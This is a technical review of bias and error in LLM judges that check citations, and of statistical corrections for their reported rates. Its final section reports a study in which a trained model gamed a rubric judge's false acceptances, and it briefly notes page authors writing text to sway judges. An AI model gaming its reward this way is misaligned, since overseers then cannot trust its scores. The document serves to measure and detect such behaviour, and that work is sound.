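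A language model can be a biased judge even when the question is factual and the answer is yes or no. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) had models judge whether answers met objective criteria. In the worst case, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to overrate its own output as that of an unrelated model. More reasoning didn't reduce the bias on a test of instruction-following, and asking about one criterion at a time made the bias slightly worse. A committee of judges from five model families reduced it.

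Hiding the name of the model that wrote a text does little to stop a judge from favouring its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranking medical answers placed their own answers higher than outside judges did, even without knowing who wrote them. The bias shrank by about 8% when the judges could see the names. The judges seem to favour text that resembles their own, whether or not they recognise it. An audit that compares several companies' systems is therefore safer with a judge from a company it isn't auditing, or with a panel of judges from several model families. If the audit covers only one system, the preference would change the support rate but not a ranking.

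### Confident wording and reputable addresses

A judge might accept a fluent claim because nothing in it sounds wrong. Thakur and colleagues warned GPT-4o about this but didn't test it without the warning. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites research by Wataoka and colleagues in which judges gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, regardless of who wrote it. This is a plausible mechanism for a fluency bias, though those judges were scoring quality rather than whether a source supports a claim.

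Leung and colleagues' judges missed claims that understated something or mixed truth with error more often than they missed reversed statements. Changes of degree are harder to notice than changes of direction. The result doesn't show that confident wording persuades a judge.

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* found that judges were more likely to reject claims that used different vocabulary from the source video. These rejections could be correct, since a system that strays from the source's words may also stray from its facts. But a judge that relied partly on matching words would also reject such claims more often, including accurate paraphrases, and would accept false claims that borrow the source's phrases. The analysis can't show which explanation is right because it predicts the judges' verdicts, not human labels.

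This bias is hard to test for because changing a claim's wording can also change its meaning. Changing "may reduce" to "reduces", for example, makes a claim sound more confident, but the claim then needs stronger evidence from the page, and a good judge should take that into account. To test for the bias properly, researchers would need to rewrite each claim to be clumsier or smoother without changing its meaning, have people confirm that the meaning is the same, and count the verdicts that change.

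The page's address could have a similar influence. A judge might assume that a government health site supports a sensible medical claim, or distrust a personal blog that states exactly what the claim does. Leung and colleagues' prompt shows the address above the page text, so their judges could have reacted to it, but the study didn't test this. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) includes a related experiment on question answering, in which a prompt attributes misleading statements to a biography in the journal *Nature*. Testing the effect on judgments of support would require showing a judge the same page text under different addresses.

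Until someone runs that test, removing the page's address is an easy precaution. But when a claim names its source, as in "According to the World Health Organization", the judge may need the address or the publisher's name to identify whose page it is.

A page's author can also write text intended to sway the judge, and *Task Matters* warns that making models follow their context more closely could increase this risk.

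### Where the evidence is, and evidence on both sides

A judge that overlooks the evidence will reject a supported claim, even if it has no bias about wording or source. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* tested how the evidence's position affects accuracy by moving it through a prompt of fixed length, with filler text around it. Accuracy was generally highest when the evidence was near the beginning or end of the prompt, though the effect varied between models. Qwen3-32B was more accurate with the evidence than with the claim alone, wherever the evidence appeared.

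Evidence is probably easier to find in filler text than in a real page, because a long article on one subject contains many similar sentences. An auditor can make the judge less likely to miss evidence by pointing it to likely passages or splitting the page into windows. To check whether missed evidence affects a particular audit, the auditor can sample rejected claims whose evidence should be deep in a long page.

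A judge can find evidence on both sides of a claim and still disregard one side in its verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested judges on claims with conflicting evidence, for which the right verdict was "conflicting". In one version of the test, the judge listed the evidence for and against the claim before giving its verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra gave a one-sided verdict on 27 of these claims, and in 18 of those cases its own list included evidence for the other side. The same was true of 23 of Claude Sonnet 5's 33 one-sided verdicts.

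Missed evidence can't explain these errors, because the judge had just written the evidence down. If an auditor counts conflicting sources as unsupported, each verdict that sides with the supporting page is a false acceptance. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* also has a rule for this. When the judge marks passages on both sides, the program accepts only a verdict of "conflicting evidence", and it rejects that verdict in all other cases. The rule still depends on how the judge reads each passage, but not on how it weighs them.

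## What judge errors do to reported results, and how to correct them

The main number reported in an audit is usually the share of claims that the judge accepted. A strict judge accepts a smaller share of the same claims than a lenient one, and judging more claims doesn't narrow the gap. An auditor who knows how often the judge errs can correct the number.

### From the true rate to the reported rate and back

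Let θ be the true support rate, here the share of claims that people would label as supported. The judge accepts most of the supported claims and some of the unsupported ones, so

$$\text{reported rate} = \theta\,(1 - \text{false rejection rate}) + (1 - \theta)\,\text{false acceptance rate}$$

In the PricewaterhouseCoopers test, GPT-OSS-120B had a false rejection rate of 47% and a false acceptance rate of 2.4%. GPT-5.4-mini's rates were 18.3% and 13.9%. Suppose both kept these error rates on a collection in which pages support 89% of the claims, the figure that Xu and colleagues reported for AI Overviews. They would report

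$$\text{GPT-OSS-120B: } 0.89 \times 0.53 + 0.11 \times 0.024 = 47.4\%$$

$$\text{GPT-5.4-mini: } 0.89 \times 0.817 + 0.11 \times 0.139 = 74.2\%$$

Both figures are too low because supported claims are so common that false rejections far outnumber false acceptances. On the PricewaterhouseCoopers set itself, where pages support 18.4% of the claims, GPT-OSS-120B reports 11.7% and GPT-5.4-mini reports 26.4%. The same judge can therefore understate support in one collection and overstate it in another. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reported rate is right only when θ equals the false acceptance rate divided by the sum of the two error rates. This ratio, which is also the leniency score, is 5% for GPT-OSS-120B and 43% for GPT-5.4-mini.

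Solving the first equation for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{false acceptance rate}}{1 - \text{false rejection rate} - \text{false acceptance rate}}$$

$$\frac{0.474 - 0.024}{0.506} = 89\% \qquad\qquad \frac{0.742 - 0.139}{0.678} = 89\%$$

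The denominator is Youden's J, which is zero if the two error rates add up to 1, as they do for guessing. The correction then fails. It can also give impossible answers. At these error rates, GPT-OSS-120B's reported rate can't exceed 53%, so a reported rate of 60% would be corrected to 114%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a result means the assumed error rates don't fit the data.

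A more common problem is that the auditor has only estimates of the error rates. With n verdicts in the audit, and error rates measured on m₁ supported and m₀ unsupported claims, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}\right]$$

where p is the reported rate, q₁ is the share of supported claims accepted and q₀ is the share of unsupported claims rejected. The PricewaterhouseCoopers set has 115 supported and 509 unsupported pairs. Even with an unlimited number of verdicts, the corrected 89% would have a margin of error of 16 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 9 points for GPT-5.4-mini. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 115 supported pairs, since the false rejection rate matters most when most claims are supported.

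### When error rates do not carry over

The Rogan-Gladen correction can work even when the audited collection has a different support rate from the one used to measure the judge's errors. Lee and colleagues prove that it does if the judge's probability of accepting a supported claim is the same in both collections, and so is its probability of accepting an unsupported claim.

That condition may well fail for citations. Planted errors like those of Leung and colleagues may be easier to catch than natural ones. Supported claims also vary in difficulty, because the fact is in the first line of some pages and deep in a long table on others. The measured error rates also depend on how strict the annotators were.

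Small differences in the judge's error rates have large effects on the corrected result. If GPT-5.4-mini's false rejection rate on the new collection were 13.3% instead of 18.3%, the reported figure would be 78.7%, and correcting it with the old rates would give 95.6% instead of 89%. The error would not be apparent from the corrected figure alone.

Xu and colleagues' audit, which reported a rate of 89%, illustrates how far judges' error rates can differ. The reported rate is a weighted average of the share of supported claims the judge accepts and the share of unsupported claims it accepts. If the judge does better than chance, the first share is the larger, so it must accept at least 89% of supported claims and wrongly reject at most 11%. All eight judges in the PricewaterhouseCoopers test wrongly rejected at least 18.3%. The models and prompts differed as well as the claims, but correcting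 the 89% with any of those eight judges' error rates would give a result above 100%.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) accounts for the judge's error rates in the estimate, and one version of the method lets those rates differ between parts of the data. This could help if, for example, a judge makes more mistakes on medical claims than on claims about sport. But the auditor still needs some labelled claims from each part.

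### Prediction-powered inference

A safer approach is to label a random sample of the claims in the audit itself. The simplest way to use the sample is to report the share that people call supported and ignore the judge. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), also uses the judge's verdicts on all the other claims:

$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\bar V_{\text{all}}}_{\text{judge's rate on the unlabelled claims}} + \underbrace{(\bar Y - \bar V_{\text{sample}})}_{\text{people's rate minus the judge's rate on the sample}}$$

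If people mark 15 percentage points more of the sample as supported than the judge does, the method adds 15 points to the judge's overall support rate. If the sample is random, the estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the judge is.

A poor judge can still add noise. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ, which the auditor estimates from the data:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar V_{\text{all}} - \bar V_{\text{sample}})$$

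A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. With yes-or-no verdicts and a large audit, the best weight is close to the share of judge-accepted claims that people call supported, minus the same share among claims the judge rejected.

Suppose GPT-5.4-mini judges 98,000 claims and accepts 74.2% of them. People then label 500 more claims, drawn at random from the same audit, and the judge assesses those too:

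| | People: supported | People: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: supported** | 359 | 8 | 367 |
| **Judge: unsupported** | 81 | 52 | 133 |
| **Total** | 440 | 60 | 500 |

People support 88.0% of the sample and the judge accepts 73.4%. The weight is 359/367 − 81/133 ≈ 0.37, so

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = 0.880 + 0.37 \times (0.742 - 0.734) = 88.3\%$$

The judge accepted slightly fewer claims in the sample than elsewhere, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of unsupported claims than the rest. The method therefore adjusts the estimate slightly upward. The next table compares the possible estimates from these invented data.

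| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 74.2% | 73.9–74.5% |
| Human labels only | 88.0% | 85.2–90.8% |
| Rogan-Gladen, with error rates from the 500 labels | 89.2% | 84.2–94.1% |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 88.8% | 85.3–92.3% |
| PPI++ | 88.3% | 85.8–90.8% |

The uncorrected rate has by far the narrowest interval, but it is about 14 points off. The Rogan-Gladen correction and the original method both do worse than the 500 labels alone, and PPI++ does only slightly better than those labels.

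The three corrections rank in the same order beyond this example. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that, with large samples and yes-or-no labels, the original method is more precise than Rogan-Gladen, and no method of this general kind is more precise than PPI++ with the best weight. They also tested the methods on people's preferences between chatbot answers, with about 40 to 50 human labels per comparison. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. In some comparisons, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true value. The judges in these tests were poor, so the differences would be smaller for a good citation judge.

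When the only labels come from another collection, Rogan-Gladen is still useful, but prediction-powered inference would be a mistake. For example, GPT-5.4-mini accepts 8 points more claims than people do on the PricewaterhouseCoopers set. If those labels were used to correct its 74.2% acceptance rate on a collection where the true rate is 89%, the original prediction-powered method would subtract 8 points and give 66%.

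### How many claims to label, and which ones

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a simple rule for planning. The verdicts reduce the number of human labels needed by roughly R², the squared correlation between verdicts and labels. For yes-or-no verdicts,

$$R^2 = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)\,J^2}{p(1-p)}$$

The number of labels for a 95% interval of ±w is then about

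$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\;\theta(1-\theta)\,(1 - R^2)}{w^2}$$

The table applies this to a collection in which pages support 89% of claims. The last row shows a hypothetical judge with a false rejection rate of 3% and a false acceptance rate of 5%.

| Judge | Labels saved | For ±5 points | For ±3 points | For ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 150 | 420 | 940 |
| GPT-OSS-120B's error rates | 10% | 135 | 380 | 850 |
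| GPT-5.4-mini's error rates | 24% | 115 | 320 | 720 |
| 3% and 5% | 73% | 40 | 115 | 260 |

A mediocre judge saves little labelling, even if it checks 98,000 claims. An auditor who has such a judge but wants only the overall support rate might reasonably skip the judge and label a few hundred claims by hand. The judge's verdicts are more useful for finding individual bad citations or comparing many subjects.

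The Rogan-Gladen correction needs an even better judge to be more precise than labelling alone. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if 89% of claims are supported and the judge's two error rates are equal, both rates must be below about 7.6%.

The smallest numbers in the table are optimistic. Forty labels would include only four or five unsupported claims, too few to choose the weight or calculate an interval reliably. *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves that PPI++ can do worse than the labels alone in small samples, because it must estimate the weight. For normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation is at least 1/√(n − 2). GPT-OSS-120B's correlation of 0.32 would meet that threshold with about 12 labels, though verdicts aren't normally distributed. A couple of hundred labels is a sensible minimum for most audits.

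The auditor should draw claims at random from everything the judge assessed, including the claims it rejected. Sampling a fixed number of claims for each verdict also works, but only if the auditor weights the results to restore the original proportions. Spreading the sample over many answers helps because the formulas treat each claim as independent, but claims from the same answer share pages and often have the same fault.

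The auditor also needs to finish the judge's prompt before using the labels to make the correction. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to train a model and to correct it makes the errors look smaller than they are and the intervals too narrow. Rewriting a prompt until it fits the labelled claims has the same effect.

None of these methods corrects annotators' mistakes. If annotators overlook evidence deep in long pages, their labels will understate the rate, and the corrected rate will be too low by the same amount. Its interval won't account for this error.

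### Comparing two systems

If the judge has the same error rates for two systems, the errors shrink the gap between them but don't change its direction:

$$\text{reported gap} = J \times \text{true gap}$$

A true gap of 10 points between two systems would appear as 5.1 points with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and 6.8 points with GPT-5.4-mini. The better system would still rank first, so an audit that only ranks systems may not need a correction.

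The errors no longer cancel when the judge wrongly rejects more claims from one system because of its style. Suppose pages support 89% of the claims from each of two search engines, but one copies its sources' wording and the other paraphrases. The judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims from the first and 12% from the second, and it wrongly accepts 10% of unsupported claims from both. The measured support rates will be 85.7% and 79.4%, a gap of 6.2 points even though the true rates are equal. Correcting both with the average error rates would widen the gap to 7.6 points, because the formula divides it by J, which is less than 1.

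Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this effect in real data by having models grade answers to exam questions with known solutions. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the difference as measured by the judge Mistral Large, before and after correction.

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
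|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | – |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one set of error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the wrong result much worse. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the difference. The judge was unusually bad, with a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so a citation judge is unlikely to be this inaccurate. But in mathematics, where J was higher and didn't differ significantly between the two models, the uncorrected result still put Qwen ahead by 4.6 points and the shared correction put it ahead by 8.9, when Gemma was actually ahead by 0.3. Finding no significant difference in the judge's errors is therefore weak evidence that they cancel.

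A single system can also change how closely a judge's ranking of research agents matches the experts' ranking. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.40 for all six systems and 0.70 without Elicit, whose reports the experts tended to rank lower than the judge did. The rankings concerned overall quality, not just citations, and the researchers suspect that their reformatting made Elicit's reports look worse to the experts. If so, the discrepancy would be weak evidence of judge error.

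The safest comparison uses a separate random sample of labels for each system. This requires many labels when the gap is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between support rates of 89% and 84%, an auditor needs about 730 labels per system without a judge, or about 530 using PPI++ and a judge with GPT-5.4-mini's error rates. Running both systems on the same questions can reduce these numbers.

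Fiedler recommends that studies report whether the results are corrected, where the labels came from, and which sources of uncertainty the intervals include. Studies should also report the judge's error rates for each system, with intervals. If those rates are poor or differ between systems, Fiedler advises weakening the conclusion rather than looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

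### Filtering claims

Corrections repair averages but can't identify which verdicts are wrong. A publisher or chatbot that uses a judge as a filter therefore has to live with its individual errors. Of 1,000 claims, 890 of them supported, the two judges would produce these results:

| | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Claims accepted | 474 | 742 |
| Unsupported claims among them | 3 (0.6%) | 15 (2.1%) |
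| Claims rejected | 526 | 258 |
| Supported claims among them | 418 (80%) | 163 (63%) |

Without a filter, 11% of the claims would be unsupported. Both judges remove most of these, but false rejections are the larger problem. If people review every rejected claim, most of the claims they check will be supported. Switching from GPT-5.4-mini to GPT-OSS-120B would stop about 13 more unsupported claims but require 268 more reviews, or about 21 for each extra claim stopped. A publisher of medical advice might accept that, but a travel site probably wouldn't. If a chatbot instead deletes rejected claims without review, using GPT-OSS-120B would remove almost half of the supported claims.

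A larger share of the judge's rejections is correct when bad citations are common. In a collection where pages support only 18.4% of claims, about 90% of GPT-OSS-120B's rejections would be correct, and reviewers would waste much less time.

### Using verdicts as a training reward

Random errors are less harmful in training than they may seem. With a reward of 1 for each accepted claim, supported claims receive an average of 0.82 from GPT-5.4-mini and unsupported ones 0.14, so the model being trained still gains by citing pages that support its claims. Leung and colleagues cite earlier research in which a weaker model's imperfect supervision improved a stronger one. But judges' errors follow patterns. If a judge often accepts claims that merely share the page's topic, a model can raise its reward by writing more of them.

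Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured this on a related task in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions. A judge checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as facts that the answer should mention. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some training runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others.

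Every 25 training steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same criteria as the training judge. When the training judge had newly marked a criterion as met, the researchers counted that as an error only if all three panel models disagreed.

| Training judge | Subject | Wrong credits among new ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63%, rising to 75% |
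| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini gave credit where the panel's majority did not in only about 10% of all its medical judgments. An error rate measured on ordinary answers can therefore badly understate how often the judge is wrong about the changes training produces. The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the score of the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

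Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds, all of which have close equivalents in citation checking:

| What the judge did | Share | Equivalent for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a criterion that was only partly met | 36.0% | The source gives the aspirin dose but not the starting week |
| Treated something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The page mentions "hardware upgrades" and the claim names the camera |
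| Accepted a related idea or the right general topic | 29.4% | The page is from the right court case but doesn't contain the principle |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. GPT-OSS-120B's strictness with citations made it a wasteful filter, but may be an advantage in training if a model learns to exploit false acceptances. That strictness could also discourage the model from making sound claims that are hard to verify. Nobody has tested either effect with a citation reward.

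The panel members are also models, so they may share some of the training judge's errors, and the team ran each configuration only once. The reported rates are conservative because they count only credits that all three panel members rejected.

Even with a perfect judge, training on the reward can make answers worse. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it compared answers without one. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including content, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. A model could similarly earn a reward for supported citations by making trivial claims that are easy to source. *Chaining the Evidence* limits this by giving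 the citation reward only when the final answer is correct.

Teams can look for such problems during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the same answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and treats a growing gap between their scores as a sign of reward hacking. It also leaves random criteria out of each reward so the model can't rely on a fixed template. For citations, a team could have people label a random sample of claims from several stages of training, because error rates measured at the start may no longer hold by the end.
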